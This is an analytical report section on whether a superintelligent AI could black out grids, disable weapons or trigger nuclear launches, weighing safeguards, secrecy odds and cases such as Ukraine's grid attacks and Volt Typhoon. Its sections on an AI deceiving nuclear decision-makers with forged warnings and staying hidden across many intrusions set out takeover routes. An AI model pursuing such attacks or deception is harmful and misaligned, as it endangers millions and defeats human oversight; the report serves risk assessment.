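For years, *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, provided the standard picture of a cyberattack on the US grid. In its scenario, hackers disable power stations in the Northeast, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power, according to Insurance Journal. The estimated cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Lloyd's wrote the scenario to help insurers think about a rare disaster, not as a forecast.

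In *Cyber War*, Knake and Clarke imagined a 15-minute attack on the country. By 2017, Knake was more restrained. He considered the Lloyd's scenario plausible, but expected engineers to restore power to most areas within days. He emphasized that the hackers in that scenario needed to disable only 10% of the generators they targeted. If that is right, an attacker can fail at most sites and still cause a huge blackout. The success rate of about 19% at undefended plants, from the rough calculation earlier in this report, would be enough.

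The 10% figure comes from a scenario, though, and may not hold on a real grid. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University criticize many studies of grid attacks for using invented or outdated maps of the network, which do not reflect how well a real grid withstands losses. They also want more realistic assumptions about attackers. But they note that most studies assume normal conditions and so may miss weaknesses in a grid under stress.

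*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a much smaller blackout, in which a leading cyber power attacks large infrastructure and about 1 million customers lose electricity. This doesn't refute Lloyd's, because the modeled attacker deliberately limits the damage to avoid giving clear grounds for retaliation, and an AI might have no reason to limit it.

Insurers and utilities still use the Lloyd's figures, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In more recent work, researchers mostly accept that a blackout on this scale could happen and put more emphasis on how hard it would be to cause one deliberately.

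### The $100 billion attack

The most useful study for the simultaneous-attack scenario is *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), by Matthew van der Merwe for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy. He estimates that to cause $100 billion of economic damage through the US grid, people using AI would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

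A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would total 700 million person-days without power. In Ukraine in 2015, 225,000 customers lost power for about six hours, which is about 56,000 customer-days. The first total is roughly 12,000 times the second. But a customer is often a whole household, and if each customer represents 2.5 people, the ratio falls to about 5,000.

The accidental blackouts come much closer to the size of van der Merwe's. If everyone affected in Spain and Portugal had been without power for the full 16 hours, the total would have been 40 million person-days, about a seventeenth of van der Merwe's figure. The upper limit for the 2003 North American blackout is 200 million person-days, though most people got their power back well before the fourth day.

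Van der Merwe examines two ways of causing the $100 billion blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, so that the outage lasts as long as the repairs, or trigger a cascade and then keep operators from restoring power. He thinks attackers are held back because they lack the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. He doesn't find one narrow technical problem that AI would have to solve in either case.

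He concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for expensive precautions aimed specifically at it. An AI that let relatively unskilled people carry it out would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them.

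Van der Merwe thinks an attack causing $10 billion in damage seems qualitatively easier and might make a better threshold for triggering precautions. At the same cost per person per day, it would take 70 million person-days without power, such as one day for 70 million people. That would be a somewhat worse cascade than the one in Spain and Portugal, but the power would not have to stay off for a week. The higher estimate for the 2003 blackout is also $10 billion, in 2003 dollars.

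CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* expresses more concern about a mass outage. It notes that defenders have a coordination problem too, since US agencies have had trouble working together even on smaller incidents.

### Would coordination stop a superintelligence?

A superintelligence probably wouldn't have the staffing problems that human attackers have. Van der Merwe's study is about human attackers with AI tools, who have to find and manage enough skilled people. Knake similarly expected an attack on the US grid to take a broad team many months, if not years. A superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to each utility, and every copy would have all the skills of the others. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face divided work among hundreds of copies, though they attacked only one company.

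A superintelligence could therefore overcome the coordination limits that today's attackers face, if it had enough computers to run its copies. The Polish attack also shows that hitting many sites at once is not always enough to cause a blackout. Human hackers used a partly automated plan to hit more than 30 similar sites on the same day, but failed to cut off anyone's power.

The AI would also have to learn how each site is set up and stay hidden at all of them until the strike. After the strike, people would know they were under attack. They could disconnect control systems from outside networks and send crews to work the equipment by hand. If the AI had relied on opening switches, it would then lose the access it needed to keep them open. Physical damage would last longer, but to cause it the AI would have to get past the protection on many transformers at once.

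Manual operation is a design safeguard, but it may be getting weaker. A SANS Institute report cited by Knake credits manual control with limiting the damage from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Knake adds that most experts thought the complexity of the US grid would make switching to manual control difficult there, and that some newer systems might have no manual controls. He wanted utilities to practice manual operation every year. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that replacing human operators with AI could remove a barrier to attacks and make recovery harder.

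Van der Merwe thinks fear of retaliation restrains states. It might have less effect on an AI with no population or territory to protect, though the AI would still have data centers to lose.

### Separate grids

No single cascade could black out the world, because the world has many separate grids. The contiguous United States has three main ones, in the east, the west and Texas. Most of the links between them convert the current in a way that stops disturbances from spreading between grids. A region can also disconnect from the rest of its grid. Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European system as they collapsed, and ENTSO-E reports no significant disturbance beyond a small part of France. To black out several continents, an AI would have to collapse each grid separately, and the grids have different equipment and operators.

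Operators could also deliberately divide a grid into islands during an emergency. *Weathering the Storm* (2026), from the US research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL, proposes drawing the islands' boundaries in advance, starting with the areas where one operator already balances supply and demand. Operators would have to cut off some customers in islands with too few power stations, which is much better than every customer losing power. They would have to decide quickly, as the cascade in Spain and Portugal left operators about 90 seconds.

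Wind and solar farms spread generation over many more sites. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) describes this as an advantage because an attacker has to disrupt more targets, while *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that it also gives attackers more ways in. Both effects appeared in Poland, where the hackers got into dozens of small sites, but losing any one of them would have mattered very little. A fault shared by thousands of such sites, however, could remove as much power as losing several large stations.

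## Weapons and nuclear forces

An AI would find it much easier to disable weapons than to use them. The scenario's claim about armed forces combines four possibilities: disabling weapons, taking control of conventional ones, launching nuclear missiles directly, and deceiving people into launching them. An AI that attacked aircraft or power grids would also have a reason to act against armed forces, because they could destroy its data centers.

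### Disabling weapons

A modern weapon depends on many computers that are not part of it, such as those that plan missions, order spare parts and pass on commands. In January 2009, a computer worm called Conficker, which was spreading indiscriminately, got into the French navy's network. According to press reports, some fighter aircraft could not take off because their crews were unable to download flight plans.

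The best public evidence about the weapons themselves comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed tests that Pentagon teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development. Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team could see what the operators saw on their screens and interfere with it. One team went unnoticed for several weeks. Another rebooted a system, and the operators suspected nothing because they were used to unexplained crashes. Developers were also slow to fix known problems, and in one system they had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier test had found.

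The testers mostly used fairly simple methods, so a superintelligence would presumably have done better. The tests are weaker evidence about remote attacks. One system kept out remote attackers but failed against people with physical access. Officials from one program also complained that testers got more information and access than a real enemy would have. National Security Agency officials rejected that complaint, saying a real enemy could spend years gathering the same information. GAO didn't name the weapons, and developers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

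Progress since then has been slow. In 2021 GAO found that three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the military awarded them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants all its information technology organizations to adopt "zero trust" by 2027, which means their networks would keep checking every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside. As of July, the Pentagon still planned to write separate guidance for weapon systems later. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines intends to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts, when it will have less time and money to fix problems. The Pentagon's major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. At the rate AI is improving, a weapon designed today will face far more capable attackers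 by the time troops receive it.

Independent testing has also shrunk. In May 2025, the defense secretary told the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop any work the law did not require and to cut civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office now oversees 173 programs, down from 265. The networks that connect the weapons also have problems. In *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the defense of those networks, says the ways an enemy could use AI agents are "mind-boggling" in their complexity.

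A very capable AI could therefore plausibly disable many advanced US weapons for a while, but it is much less plausible that it could disable all weapons. Armies own enormous numbers of rifles, mortars, old trucks and unguided shells that have no computer, or have one that isn't connected to anything, so even a superintelligence would have no physical way to send them a signal. This limit matters because soldiers could attack a data center without advanced weapons, using only a few trucks of explosives.

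### What remote control cannot do

An AI can use a weapon only if it has a working connection to the weapon's steering, sensors and trigger, and the weapon is ready to fire. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and claimed that its engineers had taken control of the drone by feeding false data to its navigation system. US officials blamed a malfunction. Even if Iran's claim is true, Iran gained only one unarmed aircraft and had people on the ground to collect it.

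Most weapons need people to fuel, load, arm and repair them. An AI that took over a parked bomber could not load bombs onto it. It could do more with weapons that crews had already loaded, such as the dozens of missiles aboard a warship, but it could fire each one only once. Dubber and Lazar compare losing control of a single robot weapon to an industrial accident rather than a catastrophe.

If an AI seized 200 armed drones carrying four missiles each, and every missile hit its target, it would make 800 strikes. The drones would then have to land within about a day, and nobody would be willing to reload them. Ukraine's grid was still working after about seven times as many Russian strikes. Surprise and hitting everything on the same day would help the AI, but 800 missiles would not defeat a large country.

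### Weapons that need fewer people

Armed forces are trying to use fewer people to operate their weapons. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and robots across the US military.

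The command does not exist yet, but Hegseth has ordered officials to prepare for it by October 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress may need to pass a law to give it the budget powers Hegseth wants. The army is moving sooner. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists what the army wants to field by fiscal 2028, including autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles, and supply boats.

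War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains that US policy does not require a human to approve each use of force by an autonomous weapon, though many people believe it does. Its author is a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the policy in 2023. The policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use, in addition to the usual checks.

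Autonomy makes some attacks on drones harder. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or perhaps imitate, but an autonomous drone can finish its mission without one. This proved valuable in the war in Ukraine, and it would also give an AI fewer chances to take over a drone in flight.

Attacks on the software before launch are more dangerous when a drone has no pilot to notice a problem or refuse an order. If a factory installs the same program in 50,000 drones, one corrupted update could affect them all. The main safeguard would then be the people who write and test the software, and the Pentagon has just reduced its independent testing.

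Robotic supply boats would also remove some of the people between a depot and a weapon. Weapons will always need fuel and ammunition, but the need for people to deliver them is a safeguard that designers could remove. That safeguard is still strong because people load the boats and repair the engines. It would be much weaker if machines did all the work from the factory to the launcher. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider whether swarms of autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, and discuss at length what might prevent armed forces from building swarms that large.

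### Launching nuclear weapons directly

To launch American nuclear missiles, an AI would have to get past several barriers. Only the president can order a launch, and officers check the president's identity with secret codes before sending the order on. Two officers in an underground control center must then confirm that the order is genuine and turn their keys together. A second center normally has to do the same before a missile leaves its silo. Many weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code.

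The networks that carry launch orders are separate from the public internet, and some of their equipment is very old. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one part of the system until 2019. In February 2019, US commanders told the Senate that the cyber threat to these networks was small because the old equipment had so few connections. This protection is weakening as the armed forces replace the old equipment, because commanders want faster networks that share data with other systems. The old networks had flaws too. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2017 that investigators in the 1990s had found a weakness that might have let outsiders send launch orders to submarines.

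Submarines have a further protection, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Navies use a frequency of 20 kilohertz to reach submarines, and after 10 meters of seawater such a signal has about 0.4% of its strength left, which a sensitive receiver can still detect. An FM radio signal fades to 0.4% in about 14 centimeters. A submerged submarine can therefore receive short, slow messages through an antenna near the surface, and it normally sends nothing back. An AI could not operate the submarine's computers from a distance, but it could send the crew a false order if it had broken the codes.

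Other nuclear states have different safeguards. British submarine crews can fire without a code from London, so Britain relies on the officers' discipline. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, though US officials believe it now keeps some mounted. India and Pakistan have probably also stored many of theirs separately. Russia's Perimeter system would help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, but outside experts disagree about how much of the system is automatic. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. If officials follow that law literally, an AI could provoke a launch by attacking the command system, without controlling a missile.

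| Barrier | Physical limit | Design safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | No signal crosses a gap with no wire or radio link | People decide what to connect and what to carry across |
| Two-person rule | None, since engineers could wire around the keys | Crews, training and the wiring of the launch circuit |
| Coded locks | None | The secrecy of the codes and the quality of the lock |
| Submerged submarines | Seawater blocks all but very slow signals | Crews check each order and can refuse it |
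| Warheads in storage | Someone or something must move and mount them | Governments choose to store them separately |

Most of these barriers are design safeguards, but an AI would have to defeat several for each type of weapon. To launch an American missile directly, it would probably have to send the missile's crew a convincing false order. Even then, most of the world's warheads would be out of reach. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, only about 2,100 of some 12,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2025, nearly all of them Russian or American.

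Preventing a launch would be easier. In October 2010, an equipment fault in Wyoming cut launch crews off from 50 missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft.

### Promises to keep humans in charge

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, made a similar commitment. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the US-Chinese commitment as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. Russia has not made an equally clear public promise.

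AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi could easily agree to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither would ever have given that decision to a machine. That is probably true, but leaders may be much more willing to let AI sort the information they base the decision on, which such promises barely address. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, expects AI to be used in nuclear command and communications and in autonomous nuclear weapons. Russia is already developing one such weapon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon.

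Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that an AI could make a mistake and leave human operators with too little time or information to challenge it. A person would still make the final decision, as governments have promised, but might only be approving what a screen displayed. Those promises bind only governments, so they offer no protection against an AI that breaks in.

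### Deceiving the people who decide

Researchers have paid most attention to AI influencing human decisions, because this would bypass the locks and keys on the weapons themselves. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) describes the same concern, that computers could lead people to make devastating decisions.

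On November 9, 1979, screens at several US command posts falsely showed a huge Soviet missile strike because someone had accidentally fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

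On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

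A skilled deceiver could avoid the mistakes that gave these alarms away. It could show hundreds of missiles instead of five, which would have removed Petrov's best reason for doubt. The check that worked in 1979 would be harder to defeat, because US officers look for confirmation from both heat-detecting satellites and radars that track objects, and they can phone the people who run them. An AI would have to corrupt both sets of data at the source, keep them consistent from minute to minute, and perhaps imitate the voices on the phone. It could not rehearse any of this on the real system without risking discovery. Any claim that a superintelligence could do it anyway rests on an assumption about its capabilities.

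Officers would have little time to uncover the deception. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. Satellites detect a launch within a minute or two, but radars can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. Briefing the president and sending the order also take time, so a president who wanted to launch before the warheads landed might have ten minutes or less to decide.

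The missiles' flight time is a physical limit that helps the attacker, but the hurry to respond is partly a matter of policy. The United States and Russia keep land-based missiles ready to launch before incoming warheads can destroy them. A president could wait to see whether anything exploded, since submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. If governments planned to wait, false warnings would be much less dangerous, though leaders who believed the warning might still find waiting very hard.

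An AI could also spend months feeding leaders false intelligence about an enemy's plans, so that they already expected an attack when the false warning came. Petrov would have found it harder to judge the 1983 warning false if his superiors had told him that morning to expect war. But leaders usually have many sources of information, including diplomats and rival intelligence agencies, so the AI would have to mislead most of them or get leaders to ignore the others.

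### Nuclear war by accident

AI agents built for cyberattacks could set off a nuclear crisis that neither they nor any person intended, because some systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The same satellite may carry orders to tank units and nuclear bombers, so an attack meant to disrupt the tanks could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. A government that feared losing its missiles might then use them first.

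Agents that work without human direction could raise this risk. They make attacks on military systems cheaper, so there are more chances for one to reach the wrong computer. They are also less predictable than ordinary malicious software, and the people who deploy them may be too confident about where they will stop. If an agent had escaped its owners' control, the victim might blame a rival government that had nothing to do with the attack. Maas and colleagues identify six ways that using AI in, around or against nuclear forces could make nuclear war more likely.

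Cyberattacks between states have rarely led to serious escalation so far. No government went to war over NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017 that caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. With enough time, leaders can call each other and establish what happened. An attack on banks or hospitals would usually allow that time, but an intrusion near nuclear command systems during a crisis might not. The use of hotlines also depends on political relations. In November 2024 the Kremlin said a special line to Washington was not in use.

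A simultaneous attack could easily be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war, because many planners would expect such a war to begin with satellites, power and military communications all failing within hours. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on important state or military sites if losing them would disrupt Russia's nuclear forces. The 2018 US nuclear policy also left open a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks on infrastructure or warning systems.

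An AI that needed data centers and electricity would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war. It could leave early-warning satellites and nuclear communications alone, or announce that no government was responsible for the attack. But governments might not believe the announcement. The AI would also have to know which of thousands of military systems had a nuclear role, which governments keep secret. The more of a country's forces it disabled, the more likely it would be to hit a system with a nuclear role by mistake.

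### RAND's nuclear scenario

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, looked for a way AI could use nuclear weapons to kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarizes the three routes they considered. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive leaders with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it could take control without permission, probably through computer networks at a future time when safeguards were weak.

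The researchers found no plausible way for any of these routes to end in extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that this would hold even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and widely spread. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

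A rough calculation suggests that nuclear explosions would destroy only a small part of the Earth's land. Suppose each of 12,000 warheads destroyed everything within 5 km, which overestimates the range of most of them. Each would destroy about 79 square kilometers, for a total of about 940,000 square kilometers, or 0.6% of the Earth's land. The 2,100 warheads on high alert would destroy about 0.1%. The explosions could still kill hundreds of millions of people, because cities also take up only a small part of the land.

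Famine would probably kill many more. Climate scientists led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. About 3 billion would survive, which fits RAND's conclusion, but a catastrophe that falls short of extinction could still kill most of humanity.

Vermeer argues that to kill everyone, an AI would have to aim to cause human extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Nuclear war would make it especially hard for the AI to keep running, because warheads would hit the places where power stations, chip factories and the people who run them are concentrated.

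Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that extinction could still follow later, once an AI had gained control. It is fair to object that surviving the first attack would not make people safe, but a nuclear war would be a poor way to gain control because it would destroy much of what the AI needed. RAND's researchers acknowledge that methods could work together. An engineered disease would not have to kill more than 99% of the people it infected if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors lived. The AI would need to save some warheads for this and keep a way to launch them after the countries that maintained them had collapsed.

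## Striking many targets at the same moment

An AI that could break into every kind of system described so far would still need to strike all its targets before the first attacks alerted the people defending the rest. On September 11, 2001, one of the four hijacked airliners took off more than 25 minutes late. Its passengers learned by phone that other planes had hit the World Trade Center, and they fought back. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field instead of reaching its target.

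The AI could easily time the attacks to start together, because computers can keep their clocks within a fraction of a second of one another. Having every attack ready at the same time would be much harder. The AI would need time to study each target, so its earliest intrusions would have to keep working undetected until the last one was ready. During that time, the targets' owners would change passwords, replace equipment and shut plants for maintenance. If these routine changes closed off 2% of the remaining intrusions each month, the AI would lose about 22 out of 100 in a year, even if nobody detected any of them. It could break in again, but each new attempt would risk detection.

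No single moment suits every target, either. Late afternoon in New York, when many US flights are in the air, is late evening in Paris and early morning in Tokyo. An AI that struck everywhere at once would find many aircraft parked and some grids with plenty of spare capacity. Greater intelligence wouldn't change that, though the AI could spread its strikes over a few hours if it thought defenders would react slowly.

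### How many strikes have to work

Suppose an AI has prepared attacks on 100 targets, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. For a 50% chance that all 100 succeed, each attack would need about a 99.3% chance of success.

Most attackers can accept some failures. If 60 successes out of 100 are enough, an attacker with a 70% chance at each target will succeed about 99% of the time. At 50% per target, that falls to about 3%. An AI that had never tried its attacks on the real equipment might not know which rate was right. If it thought 50% and 70% were equally likely, it would estimate its overall chance of success at about 51%.

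An attacker could cause blackouts and ground flights even if only some of the strikes worked. If disabling 10% of targets is enough, as in the Lloyd's blackout scenario, an attacker with a 19% chance of success at each of 100 targets would reach that threshold more than 99% of the time. Disabling armed forces comes closer to requiring every strike to work, because a few surviving units could destroy a data center. The full scenario also requires success against aviation, satellites, grids and weapons together, and a 90% chance of success against each would give a combined chance of about 66%.

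These figures don't apply if the targets share a component. Suppose all 100 run the same software, and the AI relies on one flaw that has a 70% chance of still being there when it attacks, so the attack works either everywhere or nowhere. The chance of hitting all 100 rises from almost nothing to 70%, but the chance of hitting at least 60 falls from 99% to 70%. Real targets would be somewhere in between, with some shared weaknesses and some local differences.

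### How long the preparations stay secret

The same kind of calculation works for secrecy. If the AI hides in 100 targets for 12 months, it must go unnoticed for 1,200 target-months. With a 1% monthly chance of discovery at each target, the chance that nobody finds anything is 0.99^1,200, or about 0.0006%. That chance rises to about 30% if the monthly discovery rate is 0.1%, and to about 89% if it is 0.01%. Nobody knows what the rate would be for a superintelligence.

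These figures assume that any discovery ends the plan. If the AI instead lost only one target per discovery, it would lose about 11 of the 100 in a year at a 1% monthly rate. With a 70% chance at each remaining target, it would still have about a 70% chance of at least 60 successes. The plan's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether finding one intrusion leads defenders to the others.

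Discovering an intrusion doesn't always stop an attack. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) reports that all the Ukrainian power companies affected by the 2015 blackout had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it. In other cases, a discovery far from the target has been enough to expose the operation. An antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, after it spread well beyond the plant.

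The most relevant case of long-term hidden access is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. A February 2024 advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, US agencies and others, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, describes signs that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. The hackers worked continuously to keep that access and learn about each network. TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years* reports that the activity didn't look like ordinary spying. The US agencies were highly confident that the group was positioning itself to reach operational technology.

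Going undetected for five years doesn't show that the group was almost impossible to find. An intrusion with a 1% chance of discovery each month has about a 55% chance of lasting five years. A group with many such intrusions would expect roughly half of them to last that long, but would have almost no chance of keeping all of them secret.

Once the agencies knew about Volt Typhoon, they urged infrastructure companies everywhere to look for similar activity. The FBI also removed the group from hijacked routers it was using to get into networks, according to Nextgov's *Chinese hackers embedded in U.S. networks for years, pre-positioning for future attacks* (2024). So one discovery put the group's other intrusions at risk, although outsiders can't tell how many survived. China never used the access for a large attack, so it's unclear how much of it would have worked.

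An AI could use a different method at each target, so that a company that found one intrusion would learn little about the others. But the AI would then lose the advantage of exploiting a flaw that many targets share, and it would have to get 100 separate methods right without fully testing any of them.

### Pagers, bombers and a raid

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at about the same time. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Former Israeli intelligence officers told CBS News that Israel had started selling Hezbollah booby-trapped radios about ten years earlier and had begun work on the pagers in 2022. US officials told reporters that Israel set off the pagers when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover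 the sabotage.

The pagers came through one supply chain, so a single deception was enough to put explosives in thousands of them, though a careful inspection could have ruined the plan. The radios show that a second strike can work even after the first has alerted everyone, if the victims don't realize what else is unsafe. But the attack is a poor model for a software-only attack, because people had to build explosives into the devices, and no command could have made ordinary pagers do the same damage.

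Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, took 18 months to prepare. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how a Ukrainian couple living in Russia set up front companies, rented warehouses and assembled 150 small drones. They hid the drones in wooden cabins and hired truck drivers who didn't know what they were carrying. The pilots trained for months but learned their targets only at the last minute. On June 1, 2025, 117 drones took off together near several air bases, one of them about 4,300 km from Ukraine.

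The secret nearly came out when a driver noticed a cabin's roof had moved and found the drones inside. He phoned his employer, who persuaded him that they were for watching wildlife. Another cabin caught fire and exploded, killing the driver transporting it. Janes' *Activity analysis* reports that Ukraine targeted five bases but that munitions meant for one exploded on the way, possibly in this accident. The attacks on the other four went ahead.

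The Security Service of Ukraine says its drones destroyed 41 Russian aircraft on June 1, 2025. Forces News gives a similar number for aircraft destroyed or damaged, but warns that it is hard to verify. US officials told Reuters at the time that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Even the lower figure was a serious loss, but Russia kept bombing Ukraine.

The US raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on January 3, 2026, left less room for failure. In a press conference recorded in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Gen. Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that the failure of one component would have endangered the entire mission. He described months of planning and repeated rehearsal. The force was ready in early December but waited about a month for the right conditions, including better weather. More than 150 aircraft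 took off from 20 bases.

Donald Trump suggested that American "expertise" had turned off the city's lights. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that a cyberattack cut power to most residents for only a few minutes, while areas near the military base where US forces seized Maduro lost it for up to 36 hours (as summarized in La Tercera's *Cómo fue el ciberataque de Estados Unidos en Venezuela*). The Times also reported that cyber weapons disabled radar and handheld radios (as cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s new ‘non-kinetic effects cell’ bolsters Gen. Caine’s goal*).

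Guns and explosives may have caused much of the outage. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes damage at three or more substations, including apparent bullet holes and leaking oil. Experts who saw the footage thought the physical damage could explain the outages without any hacking. A Venezuelan engineer who now works in Spain and has a team in Venezuela said there had been no widespread blackout. U.S. Cyber Command has confirmed that it contributed "cyber effects and intelligence," but that doesn't establish what cut the power.

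If hackers did switch off part of Venezuela's grid, they had support from aircraft that could attack whatever stayed on. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* argues that bombs are more certain to work than cyber operations, and that a large cyberattack could have exposed access the US might want later. Venezuela's grid was also in poor condition, which made it an easier target than most. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that finding the cyber targets had probably taken months, compared with days for the targets of physical attacks.

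Hacking may have been more valuable for gathering intelligence than for cutting power. In *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, Matishak (2026) quotes the CIA's deputy director as crediting cyber operations with the intelligence that let US forces find and seize Maduro within four minutes of landing. The deputy director has an interest in praising his own agency, but his account fits the months of preparation that Caine described.

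The raid also succeeded even though Maduro had received a warning. According to an intelligence report described in Barraez (2026), *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar*, defense minister Vladimir Padrino López warned of the danger on December 28 and proposed canceling Christmas leave and raising military readiness across the country, but Maduro ignored him. US ships had been waiting offshore for weeks, so Venezuela's leaders knew an attack was possible but didn't know the day.

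All three operations involved people on the ground or in the air. They are good evidence that attackers can coordinate many strikes, but much weaker evidence that an AI could do so with software alone. They were also much smaller than the attack this report considers. The largest involved thousands of devices, but these belonged to one organization and came from very few sources.

### Speed, intensity and control

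Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations face a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces effects after it starts. Intensity depends on how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach. Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of tampering with it. Other things being equal, an attacker who improves one of these tends to lose some of the others.

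Hackers work in secret and through machines that someone else designed. If they hurry, they have less time to study the system and make more mistakes. Attacking more targets gives more people a chance to notice, and achieving precise effects requires more time to learn how the system behaves. Maschmeyer tested these tradeoffs on five operations against Ukraine that researchers or governments have linked to Russia.

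| Operation | Preparation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the computers from backups before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Staff restored power by hand within six hours |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | The part meant to cause lasting damage failed, and power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | The program destroyed data on a large scale and spread far beyond what its makers could control |
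| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | The program stayed under control but had little effect |

The Kyiv attack is the most relevant to the scenario. The hackers had already caused one blackout in Ukraine and spent another year on more ambitious software. But they missed a quirk in how the equipment handled network addresses, so it couldn't process their commands. They would have found the mistake by running a full test on the real substation, but that would have given them away.

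NotPetya took only six months to prepare but did by far the most damage. Maschmeyer attributes this to a loss of control, since the program hurt companies that Russia had no evident reason to attack. An AI might not care about unintended victims, but it would care if a program that spreads unpredictably could reach its own data centers or their power supply.

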